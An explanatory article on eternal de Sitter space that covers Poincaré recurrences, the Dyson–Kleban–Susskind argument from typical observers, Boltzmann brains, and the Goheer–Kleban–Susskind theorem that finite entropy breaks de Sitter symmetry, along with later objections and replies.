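# Eternal de Sitter space: the Goheer–Kleban–Susskind theorem and the argument from typical observers

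## De Sitter space, recurrences and the two papers of 2002

De Sitter space is the empty, exponentially expanding spacetime that general relativity gives when the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, is positive. Since 1998 astronomers have had strong evidence that the expansion of our universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is a small positive cosmological constant. If that explanation is right and the constant never changes, our universe is evolving toward de Sitter space.

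In 2002 the Stanford physicist Leonard Susskind and his collaborators wrote two papers on whether de Sitter space can last for ever. In August Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* that a universe like ours would be extremely unlikely in an eternal de Sitter space, meaning one that never decays into anything else. In December Goheer, Kleban and Susskind gave a different argument against eternal de Sitter space in *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*. Both papers treat de Sitter space as a closed box with a finite entropy, so this section explains that picture first.

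### The horizon and its temperature

Expansion dilutes matter and radiation, but the energy density of a cosmological constant stays the same, so the constant eventually dominates. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, cites the cosmic no-hair theorem, which implies that our universe will evolve toward the geometry of de Sitter space. Objects farther away than roughly 10^10 light-years will then be permanently out of reach, because the space in between expands too fast for even light to cross it. This limit is a horizon, which resembles that of a black hole except that it surrounds us.

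The region inside it, which can both receive signals from an observer and send signals back, is the observer's causal patch. In coordinates that cover only the patch, the geometry is

ds² = R² [(1 − r²) dt² − dr²/(1 − r²) − r² dΩ²],

where R is the radius of the de Sitter space (the inverse of its expansion rate, with the speed of light set to 1), dΩ² measures angles on a sphere, and r runs from 0 at the observer to 1 at the horizon. Nothing on the right-hand side changes with the time t. Someone who sticks to the patch can forget about the expansion and picture a static, spherical cavity. At r = 1 the factor in front of dt² vanishes, as it does at the edge of a black hole.

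Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that quantum effects near a black hole's horizon make the hole radiate like a warm body. Soon afterwards Gary Gibbons and Hawking found that the de Sitter horizon does the same. Its temperature and entropy are

T = 1/(2πR) and S = area/4G = πR²/G,

where G is Newton's constant and the other constants of nature are set to 1. A smaller cosmological constant means a larger R, hence a colder box with more entropy. For the observed value T is about 10^−33 electronvolts, tens of orders of magnitude below any temperature a laboratory has reached. The entropy is enormous. Susskind, in *Twenty Years of Debate with Stephen*, a talk for Hawking's sixtieth birthday, puts R at about 10^60 Planck lengths (the Planck length, some 10^−35 metres, is the natural unit of quantum gravity), which makes S about 10^120. Carroll's figure is 10^122. The gap is a matter of rounding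 R, and neither argument depends on it.

### Horizon complementarity

In ordinary quantum field theory, the causal patch has a temperature and an entropy but is not a closed system. Whatever disturbs it eventually leaves through the horizon, and the patch settles into its vacuum state, much as a cup of coffee cools by giving its heat to the room. To treat the patch as closed, Susskind and his co-authors needed a further assumption, horizon complementarity. It holds that a quantum theory of one causal patch, as an isolated system that loses no information, is a complete description. Whatever we would ordinarily place beyond the horizon is then encoded on the horizon.

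The assumption grew out of a long dispute about black holes. Hawking had concluded that when a black hole evaporates, all information about what fell into it is lost. Standard quantum mechanics rules this out, since the exact present state of an isolated system determines its past state. Susskind and the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft argued that the information comes back out in the radiation the black hole emits. But general relativity predicts that a person falling into a large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon and carries the information inside. The information would then exist both inside the black hole and in the radiation, and quantum mechanics also forbids copying an unknown state.

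In 1993 Susskind, Thorlacius and Uglum, in *The Stretched Horizon and Black Hole Complementarity*, proposed that the contradiction exists only for an imaginary observer who sees both sides of the horizon. Someone outside sees the horizon as a hot membrane that absorbs, scrambles and re-emits everything that lands on it. Someone falling through finds no membrane, and the two can never compare their observations. One of the paper's postulates, important here, is that a black hole seen from outside is a quantum system with discrete energy levels, and the number of its states is the exponential of its entropy.

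In the birthday talk, Susskind works through an attempt to observe both copies. A second observer stays outside, collects the information from the radiation, then jumps in after the first and waits for a message. The information can't be read from the radiation until the hole has radiated away about half its entropy. After that delay, the first observer has only about exp(−M²) of time to send the message, where M is the hole's mass in Planck units. A signal that short needs an energy of about exp(M²), far more than the whole black hole contains.

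In February 2002, Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind extended the principle to de Sitter space in *Is There Really a de Sitter/CFT Duality*. They argued from a fairly close analogy with black holes, whose geometry near the horizon is identical to that of de Sitter space. The best-understood black holes are in anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant, and the map of which regions can signal to which has the same shape for them as for de Sitter space. String theorists also have an exact quantum theory of everything outside the horizon of these black holes, and in that theory no information is lost.

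For de Sitter space nobody had such a theory, and Goheer and colleagues state that they assume one exists. In *De Sitter Holography* (2021), Susskind still called the idea a "central hypothesis". *A Measure of de Sitter Entropy and Eternal Inflation* (2007) gives one reason for doubt. A finite number of states seems natural for a black hole, which has a limited size, but this is much less clear for de Sitter space, which has infinitely large spatial sections in at least one way of slicing it into moments of time. Defenders of complementarity correctly answer that no observer ever has access to more than one patch, but this does not prove that the patch is a closed system.

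### From finite entropy to recurrence

If the de Sitter entropy is a real count of states, an argument close to textbook physics shows that the patch must have a discrete spectrum, meaning separate energy levels with only finitely many below any given energy. Entropy is essentially the logarithm of the number of quantum states per unit of energy. If the energy levels formed a continuum, that number would be infinite and so would the entropy. Physicists do quote finite entropies for continuous systems, but only by dropping an infinite constant, as Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind remark. In the discrete spectrum, the typical gap between neighbouring levels is about exp(−S). Tom Banks and Willy Fischler had made the stronger conjecture that the total number of independent states is finite, but neither of the 2002 arguments requires this.

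An isolated quantum system with a discrete spectrum never settles down for good. Its state is a sum of parts, one for each energy level Eₙ, and as time passes each part only rotates, like the hand of a clock, at a rate set by Eₙ. The distance between the state at time t and the state at the start satisfies

distance² = Σ 2|aₙ|² (1 − cos Eₙt),

where |aₙ|² is the weight of level n. The weights add up to 1, so some finite number of hands carries all but a negligible share. Any finite set of hands, whatever their speeds, will at some moment all stand close to their starting positions together. Every cosine that matters is then near 1 and the distance is near 0. The appendix to the August paper sets out this proof, which dates from the 1950s. With a continuous spectrum the proof fails, and an infinite system can drift away from its starting state and stay away.

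Such a return is called a Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who proved the version for classical mechanics in 1890. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind illustrate the time it takes with a sealed box of gas whose molecules all start in one corner. As the gas spreads out, it forms eddies and vortices, and perhaps even life if the box is big enough. Then it fills the box evenly and all structure vanishes. On any ordinary time scale the gas stays that way, but the molecules keep moving and can eventually all return to the corner by chance. With 10 molecules, all of them are in the left half of the box about a thousandth of the time, and with 100 the fraction falls to about 1 in 10^30. In general, the recurrence time is of order exp(S), where S is the entropy of the gas when it fills the box evenly.

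The same estimate applies to the causal patch. The wait for a fluctuation from equilibrium, with entropy S, down to a state of entropy S′ is about exp(S − S′). The August paper puts the entropy of the universe at around 10^10 at the start of inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists place near the beginning. This is negligible compared with the equilibrium entropy of 10^120, so the wait is about exp(10^120). The estimate is the same in seconds or in present ages of the universe, since changing units alters the exponent by a hundred or so at most. The authors add that dismissing such times as unphysical may be a case of "extreme temporal provincialism".

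This is the time it takes to reach a state of roughly the right kind. Returning every clock hand to its place takes far longer. The August argument requires only the looser kind of return. Carroll makes the same point about later versions of the argument, which require a system that explores all the states open to it but not an exact repetition.

Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind also simulated the effect on a computer, using small artificial systems whose energy levels came from random matrices. They tracked a correlation, which measures how strongly a system's state at one time is related to its state at another. In an infinite heat bath, the correlation decays exponentially and never revives. In a system with 20 levels, it decayed at first and then turned into noise with occasional large revivals. Fluctuations of size 0.4 occurred on time scales of about 10^4 units, those of size 0.5 on scales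 of 10^6, and those of size 0.7 on scales of 10^8. A system with 20 levels is far simpler than a universe, but it clearly shows the mechanism. Ordinary quantum field theory misses the recurrences because it allows infinitely many short-wavelength vibrations near the horizon, which makes the entropy infinite and in effect makes the system an open one.

### Boltzmann's fluctuation and Eddington's objection

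The worry that the world might repeat itself is older than quantum mechanics. In the late nineteenth century the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy never falls, as a matter of overwhelming probability. Poincaré noticed that his recurrence theorem conflicted with this law. He wrote that to see heat flow from a cold body to a warm one, "it will suffice to have a little patience". Ernst Zermelo developed the remark into a formal objection, arguing that entropy cannot both rise for ever and return to its starting value.

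One of Boltzmann's answers was that the universe started in a very improbable state. Another, which he credited to his assistant Dr. Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole is, and always has been, in thermal equilibrium. If it is vast enough, some region will by chance stray far from equilibrium, and our world could be such a region. *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology* quotes this proposal from a letter that Boltzmann published in *Nature* on 28 February 1895. Living things could exist only in a region like that, so it would be no surprise to find ourselves in one.

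The English astronomer Arthur Eddington saw what was wrong with this in 1931. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is proportional to exp(−ΔS), so small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones. If we require only that a fluctuation contain mathematical physicists, we should expect the smallest one that does, with everything else in "the state of maximum disorganization". An ordered galaxy, let alone billions of them, is far more than we need. *What if Time Really Exists?* (2008) explains that the smallest fluctuation that would do is a single physicist, put together by accident out of the surrounding radiation. Richard Feynman taught his first-year students a version of the argument that anyone can check. If our order were a fluctuation, we should find disorder each time we looked at a new part of the world, but we don't.

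For most of the twentieth century, Boltzmann's picture seemed to be ruled out. An expanding universe was expected either to collapse again or to grow ever thinner and colder, and neither outcome leaves a warm system that lasts forever, in which fluctuations can occur. The discovery in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating revived the idea, because a de Sitter patch with finite entropy and a temperature just above zero, left undisturbed forever, is very nearly the universe Boltzmann imagined.

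### Which paper argues what

In the August paper, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind present a later version of Eddington's objection. They ask what kinds of livable universe the recurrences would produce, and conclude that hardly any would resemble ours. The DKS argument, named after their initials, depends on the typicality assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from some class of observers. They suggest that perhaps our world has no true cosmological constant.

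In *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*, Goheer and colleagues prove that a system with finite entropy cannot have the exact symmetry of de Sitter space, under which every causal patch is equivalent to every other. From this result, the GKS theorem, they infer more tentatively that no de Sitter phase outlasts a recurrence time. The paper is often wrongly credited with the argument from typical observers, but it contains no count of observers or universes. It cites the August paper as one of several works that argue for complementarity, as a source on the recurrence time, and for the mathematics in its appendix, but does not use its claim about typical universes.

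The mix-up is easy to understand. Kleban and Susskind co-wrote both papers, which appeared only four months apart, and both papers start from horizon complementarity and argue against eternal de Sitter space. Susskind's *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory*, a lecture written up in early 2003, probably added to the confusion, because one of its sections has almost the same title as the December paper. In that section, Susskind presents the improbable-universe argument first and then the clash with symmetry as "another difficulty". He adds that the two are related, since a gap of exp(−S) between energy levels becomes noticeable only after a time of about exp(S), which is the recurrence time.

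## The argument that recurrences make our universe untypical

Dyson and colleagues list three assumptions behind their conclusion that hardly any livable universe among the recurrences would resemble ours:

- There is a true cosmological constant. By this they mean the lowest value that the energy of empty space can take, which is far below its value during inflation.
- Horizon complementarity applies to de Sitter space.
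- Time evolution is unitary. Two different states never evolve into the same state, so a group of states keeps its number as it evolves.

All three assumptions on the list concern physics. The argument also needs the typicality assumption, applied here to livable universes, but the list omits it. Without it, someone could agree that universes like ours are rare and see no problem. Whether the typicality assumption is sound is a separate dispute.

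### Counting the histories

A microstate is a complete description of a system, down to the last particle. Since entropy is the logarithm of a number of states, the three entropies that Dyson and colleagues use translate into counts of microstates:

| Condition of the causal patch | Entropy | Number of microstates |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (nearly empty de Sitter space) | 10^120 | exp(10^120) |
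| A world that looks like ours today | 10^100 | exp(10^100) |
| The start of inflation | 10^10 | exp(10^10) |

If the patch spends about the same time in each microstate, a property known as ergodicity, then the number of microstates for each condition also measures how often that condition occurs.

The patch is lifeless nearly all of the time. Dyson and colleagues leave out those periods, along with any fluctuation in which life could not exist, because nobody is there to observe them. Inflation can start from exp(10^10) microstates, and because evolution is unitary, each of them evolves into exactly one later microstate. So of the exp(10^100) microstates that look like our present world, only exp(10^10) can have come from inflation. The fraction is exp(10^10 − 10^100), or roughly exp(−10^100).

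If we run a world like ours that did not come from inflation backwards, as the laws of physics permit, its galaxies eventually dissolve into the heat bath. Run forwards, the same history shows thermal radiation forming a world like ours through a long series of coincidences. Such histories are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions, and moving a few particles at the start would lead to a completely different outcome. But they outnumber inflationary histories by so much that they dominate any theory that leaves the starting point to chance. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact entropies, and it still holds if today's entropy is 10^90, mostly in black holes, as Albrecht and Sorbo (2004) estimate in *Can the universe afford inflation?*

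Nobody could tell such a world from ours by looking at its present state. Once the argument includes livable worlds that look different from ours, it yields a prediction we can check. Dyson and colleagues imagine turning a small fraction of the matter in the universe into microwave photons. This would raise the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the big bang, from 2.7 to 10 degrees above absolute zero. Everything else would stay the same, including the abundances of the elements.

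This world is possible, even though the extra heat would ordinarily have destroyed fragile nuclei in the early universe. Running it backwards gives a history in which a series of statistical miracles assembles and protects the nuclei. The entropy of thermal radiation in a given volume grows as the cube of its temperature, so the background at 10 K has about fifty times the entropy of ours, and the hotter world has more microstates. With Albrecht and Sorbo's figure of 10^85 for the entropy of the early universe, hot worlds would outnumber ours by more than exp(10^86) to one. Physicists in most livable worlds would therefore measure a background temperature inconsistent with their helium abundance. We measure 2.7 K, and our helium abundance agrees with the standard calculation.

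Dyson and colleagues consider the possibility that an unknown agent started the universe in a special state by setting up inflation once. The first cycle would then unfold normally, but the recurrences would still follow, and nearly all the livable worlds among them would be peculiar. A prepared beginning therefore explains our observations only if we have some reason to place ourselves in the first cycle. They also doubt that anyone could prepare such a state, because a de Sitter patch lacks the kind of boundary at which an outsider could inject energy into anti-de Sitter space.

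A failure of ergodicity could help, if histories that pass through inflation never enter the peculiar regions. The authors think this very unlikely, and it would not explain why we are in one of those histories. Some feature of physics might also favour the inflationary recurrences, but they have no idea what it would be.

### Boltzmann brains

A universe at 10 K is still an unnecessarily large fluctuation, so Eddington's objection applies to it too. Albrecht and Sorbo took that objection to its conclusion, that the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is your own brain, with false memories of astronomical data, which forms out of chaos and then quickly dissolves. UC Davis' *Cosmic Inflation, the Arrow of Time & Boltzmann Brains* credits their paper with the first use in print of the term "Boltzmann Brain".

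Carroll estimates how often this would happen. He models the patch as a thin gas of photons and gravitons (the quanta of gravity) at the de Sitter temperature T. Each particle carries an energy of about T and contributes about one unit of entropy. Making an object of mass M uses up M/T of them, so the entropy falls by

ΔS = M/T.

He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter. Its energy is then nearly 10^33 electronvolts. Since T is 10^−33 electronvolts, ΔS is about 10^66. Brains therefore form at a rate of roughly exp(−10^66), whatever the unit of time.

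Carroll then compares two imaginary universes, each as large as the region we can observe. Both contain the same number of ordinary observers, somewhere between 10^11 (the people who have lived on Earth) and 10^124 (if every star supports vast numbers of simulated minds). One universe lasts 10^18 seconds, about the present age of ours. Multiplying the rate at which Boltzmann brains form by this universe's volume and lifetime adds only about a hundred powers of ten, so the expected number of brains is practically zero. The other universe lasts for a recurrence time, which is exp(10^122) seconds using Carroll's figure for the entropy, and produces about exp(10^122) brains. Even a large error in the mass of a brain or the number of inhabited planets would not change which kind of observer is more common in either universe.

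Boltzmann brains make the problem harder to escape than the original DKS argument suggests. They outnumber ordinary observers after something like exp(10^66) years, long before a whole universe is likely to recur. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) gives the general rule that Boltzmann brains forming at any nonzero rate in a stable de Sitter vacuum eventually outnumber ordinary observers.

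Once there is a young sun and a planet far from equilibrium, evolution is a much better way of making brains than chance. Starting from equilibrium, however, chance would have to produce the sun and planet first, which requires a far larger drop in entropy than producing the brain directly. A brain could also have its memories without the remembered events having happened, since the laws of physics depend only on the present state.

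### Whether dark energy is constant

The observational case for a cosmological constant has become less clear since 2002. Dark energy is whatever drives the accelerating expansion, whether or not it is constant. The main evidence against a constant, described in Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, which produced the largest three-dimensional map of the universe so far. Combined with other measurements, the map suggested that dark energy is weakening. The signal depends on the combination, though, and a 2026 result has shifted part of the evidence back towards a constant. The signal also falls short of the level physicists require for a discovery, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think dark energy has always pushed the universe outward* (2026).

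More support for a change in dark energy came later in 2026. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports on a new catalogue of exploding stars. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covers the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, which don't quite fit the standard model of cosmology. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The acceleration itself seems less in doubt. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul questioned it in 2025, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects their conclusion.

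Even a firm discovery that dark energy is weakening would not settle the matter, because the DKS argument depends on the lowest value the vacuum energy can take. If dark energy fades to a smaller positive value and stays there, the universe still ends in a de Sitter space, with a lower temperature and more entropy, and the argument still applies, with larger numbers. The argument fails if dark energy falls to zero or below. Even dark energy that has been constant for 14 billion years could disappear later if our vacuum decays.

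### Complementarity and the cost of starting inflation

Horizon complementarity makes inflation look extremely improbable. During inflation a small horizon surrounds the observer. If the region inside it is the entire universe, the total entropy has dropped to 10^10. Albrecht and Sorbo point out that a big bang without inflation, with an entropy of 10^85, would then be more likely by a factor of about exp(10^85). Most cosmologists expect the opposite, because inflation can begin in a tiny region, which ought to be easier to produce by chance than a whole universe.

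They tried another calculation in which the surroundings keep their own entropy. A small mass first appears as a thermal fluctuation and slightly shrinks the de Sitter horizon. It then tunnels into a region that inflates, a quantum process that physicists can estimate with standard methods. The mass is the main thing that makes this sequence unlikely, and the smallest mass for which they trust the formula is a few milligrams or less, much lighter than Carroll's one-gram brain. An inflating universe full of ordinary observers would therefore be more likely to form than a single Boltzmann brain.

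They argue that the same accounting also reverses the comparison between 10 K and 2.7 K, because a fluctuation with more entropy takes more away from the horizon. This argument is less convincing. In the original example the extra photons replace matter, so the total mass, which shrinks the horizon, need not change.

The new calculation gives up complementarity, because it treats the inflating region and its surroundings as separate parts of one larger system. Albrecht and Sorbo acknowledge the strong theoretical case for the other method and don't claim to have refuted it. *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology* (2009) still lists the choice between the two methods as an open question. In *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology*, Albrecht (2014) uses toy models to show that an equilibrium universe can avoid Boltzmann brains if its fundamental constituents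 relate in a suitable way to what astronomers observe. It is unknown whether they do so in quantum gravity.

### Whether empty de Sitter space fluctuates

In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) give a more radical reply, that nothing ever happens in the de Sitter vacuum. They argue that physicists use the word "fluctuation" too loosely. An electron in its lowest orbit has no definite position, and repeated measurements give scattered results, but its state doesn't change if nobody measures it. The molecules of a warm gas, by contrast, do move about, and a brain could form only through change of this sort. The de Sitter vacuum resembles the undisturbed electron. A particle detector in it would register heat, but a working detector is far from equilibrium, and the vacuum contains no such object.

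Our universe is not in its vacuum state yet. In ordinary quantum field theory, where the patch is an open system, disturbances die away exponentially over a time comparable to the present age of the universe. Only a small number of brains could form before the patch settles into the vacuum state.

This reasoning requires infinitely many states, and Boddy and colleagues concede that it fails in the case Dyson and colleagues considered. With horizon complementarity and a single stable de Sitter vacuum, the number of states is finite. The horizon absorbs disturbances and eventually sends them back, so a universe that did not start in the vacuum state can never settle into it. Such theories "do have a Boltzmann Brain problem", they write in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015). Having infinitely many states is not enough, since a discrete spectrum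 with infinitely many levels still has recurrences; the disturbances also need somewhere to escape to. Boddy and colleagues suggest that our vacuum may be one of several in a larger theory that also contains a vacuum with no cosmological constant, as string theory may allow. Disturbances could then spread out for ever.

Their answer also depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state describes reality completely and never collapses. If states collapse at random, as some rival theories hold, they would presumably keep collapsing in the vacuum, which could produce real fluctuations. Carroll admits that there is room for doubt even under many-worlds. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that one can divide a static quantum state into consistent histories in which all sorts of things happen. If being part of such a history is enough for an event to happen,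 Boltzmann brains exist in almost every cosmological model, even in empty space at zero temperature.

### Whether recurrences would produce other histories

Tom Banks accepts both unitarity and a finite number of states, but he disputes what Dyson and colleagues infer from them. In *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* (2007), he argued that the recurrences and the history of our universe follow different Hamiltonians. A quantum system's Hamiltonian fixes its energies and determines how it changes over time. The Hamiltonian of the static patch governs the recurrences, and Banks argues that all its energies lie at or below roughly the de Sitter temperature. Low energies mean slow change, so under this Hamiltonian almost nothing happens in less than about ten billion years, and it can't describe nuclei or stars. A second Hamiltonian, which has no recurrences, must do that. It applies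 only to the small part of the system near an observer, and only until everything there has decayed or left through the horizon.

Physicists can calculate one route from empty de Sitter space to a universe like ours. The patch tunnels into a vacuum of higher energy and back, and inflation follows. Inflation wipes out nearly all traces of what came before, so every recurrence of this kind would have almost the same history. No one has done a comparable calculation for a universe at 10 K with our mix of elements, and Banks sees no reason to expect such a universe until someone does.

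This is a serious objection to the 10 K example, because Dyson and colleagues infer the strange histories by counting states and never calculate how such a history would arise. But Banks relies on conjectures of his own, which he calls his "religious credo". One is that different solutions of the equations of gravity can belong to different quantum theories, so a hot universe might not be a possible state of our patch. His best evidence for this comes from anti-de Sitter space.

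The objection doesn't apply to Boltzmann brains, because they don't need a cosmic history. Banks estimated their probability from the chance that a black hole of the same mass appears in de Sitter space, and his leading term, exp(−M/T), is the same as Carroll's. This is tiny but far larger than the probability of tunnelling to a new universe, even if we add a life-support system for the brain. Banks wondered whether a brain could work without its quantum correlations with the rest of the universe, which record its past, but he had no proof that it couldn't. Anthony Aguirre pointed out to him that, in simulations, a region about 10 megaparsecs across (some 30 million light-years) evolves much as our surroundings did, even with nothing outside it. A fluctuation of that size would also be more likely than the full tunnelling history.

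Banks avoids the problem by treating the big bang as a fixed starting point rather than a fluctuation. In his holographic cosmology, a universe that evolves life is a likely outcome among those that avoid collapsing into black holes. *Holographic Theories of Inflation and Fluctuations* (2011) takes a similar position, accepting the Boltzmann-brain objection only against theories in which the universe began as a recurrence in a finite system with an unchanging Hamiltonian. If the Hamiltonian can change with time, theorists can choose its behaviour in the far future so that the brains never form, without affecting any testable prediction. This isn't possible in the DKS model, because its Hamiltonian is fixed.

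## The theorem that finite entropy breaks de Sitter symmetry

A fixed Hamiltonian and finite entropy are enough to produce recurrences. In December 2002, Goheer, Kleban and Susskind proved that the same two conditions also rule out the exact symmetry of de Sitter space.

### Why the proof needs two copies of the patch

In classical de Sitter space, rotations and boosts (which relate observers moving at different velocities) carry any causal patch into any other without changing the physics. Goheer and colleagues use this symmetry to test whether a quantum theory describes de Sitter space. We would need such a test because the theory's variables would probably look nothing like ordinary spacetime. Physicists recognised the exact theory of anti-de Sitter space by its symmetries, which match those of the spacetime.

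Goheer, Kleban and Susskind use a universe with two dimensions of space to keep the algebra short. This universe has six basic symmetry operations, three rotations and three boosts. One rotation turns the patch about its centre, and one boost moves everything in the patch forward in time. The other four move the observer to a different patch. They can't act on the states of one patch alone, because the new patch includes regions beyond the old horizon.

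These four operations need a larger system, the thermofield double, which physicists first devised to simplify calculations about warm bodies. We take a system at temperature T, add an identical second copy, and entangle the two in the state

|ψ⟩ = Z^(−1/2) Σ exp(−Eₙ/2T) |Eₙ⟩₁ |Eₙ⟩₂,

where the sum runs over the energy levels Eₙ and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Measurements on copy 1 alone give the same results as measurements on an ordinary system at temperature T. For a warm body the second copy is fictitious, but for a horizon it represents a region of space. Someone who accelerates for ever through empty flat space has a horizon behind them and measures a temperature. The region on the far side acts as the second copy, and |ψ⟩ is simply the vacuum of the whole space. Shifting all of flat space sideways mixes the two regions, so the shift acts only on the doubled system. In de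 Sitter space the second copy is the patch on the opposite side of the universe.

The Hamiltonian of the doubled system is H = H₁ − H₂, with a minus sign because the boost that moves one patch forward in time moves the opposite patch backward. The two energies cancel in |ψ⟩, so H|ψ⟩ = 0 and the full state doesn't change in time, although each half is thermal.

### The proof

Let L be the sum of a rotation and a boost that both move the patch. The geometry of de Sitter space determines the order-dependence of the operations, and for this choice it gives

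[H, L] = HL − LH = iL.

The contradiction then follows in five steps:

1. Under time evolution, L(t) = exp(iHt) L exp(−iHt) = L exp(−t). Time here is in units of the de Sitter radius, roughly ten billion years for our universe.
2. L has no upper limit, so the authors work with exp(iL), which is a well-behaved symmetry operation. They define F(t) = ⟨α|exp(iL(t))|α⟩, the expectation value of this operation in some state |α⟩ of the doubled system. An operation that does nothing has F = 1. Since L is not zero, we can choose |α⟩ so that the size of F(0) is 1 − δ, with δ greater than zero.
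3. As t grows, L(t) shrinks towards zero and exp(iL(t)) approaches the operation that does nothing. F(t) therefore tends to 1 and stays there.
4. Finite entropy gives each copy a discrete spectrum. The energies of the doubled system are differences between two such levels. They can lie extremely close together, but they are countable, meaning that we could number them one by one. The clock-hand proof of recurrence needs nothing more, so the state keeps returning arbitrarily close to |α⟩, and F(t) keeps returning close to F(0).
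5. F(t) can't settle at 1 and also keep returning to a value of size 1 − δ. If the symmetry is exact, the spectrum of H is not countable and the entropy is infinite.

After ten units of time, exp(−t) is already about 1/22,000. In a universe like ours, the conflict between the symmetry and the finite entropy would appear only after a very long time, when something recurs. The DKS argument also relies on recurrence, but its conclusion depends on which kinds of universe recur, while the theorem requires only that F recurs.

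Susskind illustrated the conflict in 2021 with a mechanical model. A particle sits near the top of a hill that slopes down forever, with H = (p² − x²)/2, where x is its position and p its momentum. As it rolls away, x and p grow together and the difference x − p, which represents L, shrinks as exp(−t). The expansion of de Sitter space carries objects away from the centre of a patch in much the same way. Susskind then adds a wall at the foot of the hill and many particles, which collide there and reach thermal equilibrium. The entropy is now finite. Very rarely, the collisions throw a particle back to the top and x − p becomes large again, which breaks the symmetry. The same kind of fluctuation produces freak observers in this model, since enough particles thrown up together could form a galaxy or a brain.

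The theorem extends an older result about symmetry groups that, like this one, include boosts of unlimited size. *De Sitter Space With Finitely Many States* explains that such a group can't act nontrivially on a finite number of independent quantum states while preserving probabilities. Goheer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a system with infinitely many states, provided its spectrum is discrete. Applied to flat space, their proof implies that an accelerating observer's horizon has infinite entropy. This is correct in two or more dimensions of space, because the horizon then has infinite area.

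Goheer and colleagues discuss four ways to avoid the contradiction. De Sitter entropy could be infinite, the symmetry could be slightly inexact, de Sitter space could decay before it recurs, or timescales as long as the recurrence time could have no physical meaning.

### Infinite entropy

Perhaps de Sitter space has infinite entropy, and only differences in entropy are finite. Goheer and colleagues doubt this, because it is hard to see why the de Sitter horizon should have infinite entropy when a black hole's horizon has the same local geometry and finite entropy.

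*An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett* (Witten 2026) describes a calculation that gives only differences in entropy. In quantum field theory, no set of states belongs to the patch alone, because the entanglement across the horizon is infinite. Adding an observer with a clock still allows an entropy to be defined. Empty de Sitter space then has the highest entropy, as expected, and the result agrees with the area formula up to a constant that is the same for every state. The constant is unknown because the calculation discards an infinite factor.

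This calculation doesn't establish that the true entropy is infinite, because it treats gravity as a weak disturbance, and physicists already expected an infinite entropy and an unbroken symmetry in that approximation. Witten suggests a way to fix the constant, based on a proposal by James Hartle and Hawking for the quantum state of the universe, but says little about this state is well established. Banks (2025), in *Finite Entropy Implies Finite Dimension in Quantum Gravity*, argues from black holes that any region with a finite boundary has finitely many states. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture and doesn't apply directly to de Sitter space. Banks adds that a finite system can approximate, as closely as we like, the infinite one physicists have proposed for de Sitter space, so no measurement could tell them apart.

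### Approximate symmetry

If the entropy is finite and de Sitter space lasts, its patches can't be exactly alike. Stephen Shenker suggested to Goheer and colleagues that this is an anomaly, the breaking of a classical symmetry by quantum effects. The natural size of the effect is exp(−S), the same size as the gap between neighbouring energy levels. Standard approximation methods would miss an effect this small, however far physicists carried them.

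Susskind originally took the theorem to exclude eternal de Sitter space. In 2021 he argued that such a space could exist with an approximate symmetry. Exact symmetry requires the expectation value of L to decay to zero, but with discrete energy levels its square has a long-run average of about exp(−S). The levels of two patches would follow the same broad pattern but differ in detail, so recurrences would happen at different times in each. The exact symmetry might then hold only as an average over patches.

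He also proposed a gravitational origin for the violation. Very rarely, a black hole could form in the patch and grow until its horizon is as large as the cosmic horizon around it. The two horizons together have two-thirds of the entropy S of empty de Sitter space, so the probability of this happening is about exp(−S/3). Physicists calculate such probabilities by treating time as a fourth direction of space. Empty de Sitter space then becomes a four-dimensional sphere, and the space with the black hole becomes the product of two ordinary spheres. The full symmetry can't act on this second shape, just as the rotations of a sphere can't act on the surface of a doughnut. A quantum theory of gravity has to include both shapes.

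If the symmetry is only approximate, the contradiction disappears, but the DKS argument still applies. Susskind still calls a theory based on fluctuations "a very implausible framework for cosmology". He thinks the freak histories can be avoided only if de Sitter space can decay permanently into other vacua.

Another idea is to replace the symmetry with a modified one. Krishnan and Di Napoli, in *Can Quantum de Sitter Space Have Finite Entropy?*, tested a standard family of modifications, each labelled by a number q. To recover ordinary de Sitter space in the right limit, q has to be real. But these symmetries can act on a finite number of states only if q is a complex root of unity (a non-real number with some power equal to 1), so the standard versions don't help.

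### States that the symmetry leaves alone

Giddings and Marolf (2007), in *A global picture of quantum de Sitter space*, claim to have a counterexample to the theorem. They consider all of de Sitter space, which is closed like the surface of a sphere. In a closed space the total electric charge must be zero, because the field lines from any surplus charge would have nowhere to end. Gravity imposes a similar rule on the quantities that generate the de Sitter symmetries. Each must be zero in every physical state, which makes all such states exactly symmetric. To construct one, Giddings and Marolf take an ordinary state and superpose all its rotated and boosted versions. They expect the complete theory to have about exp(S) of these symmetric states.

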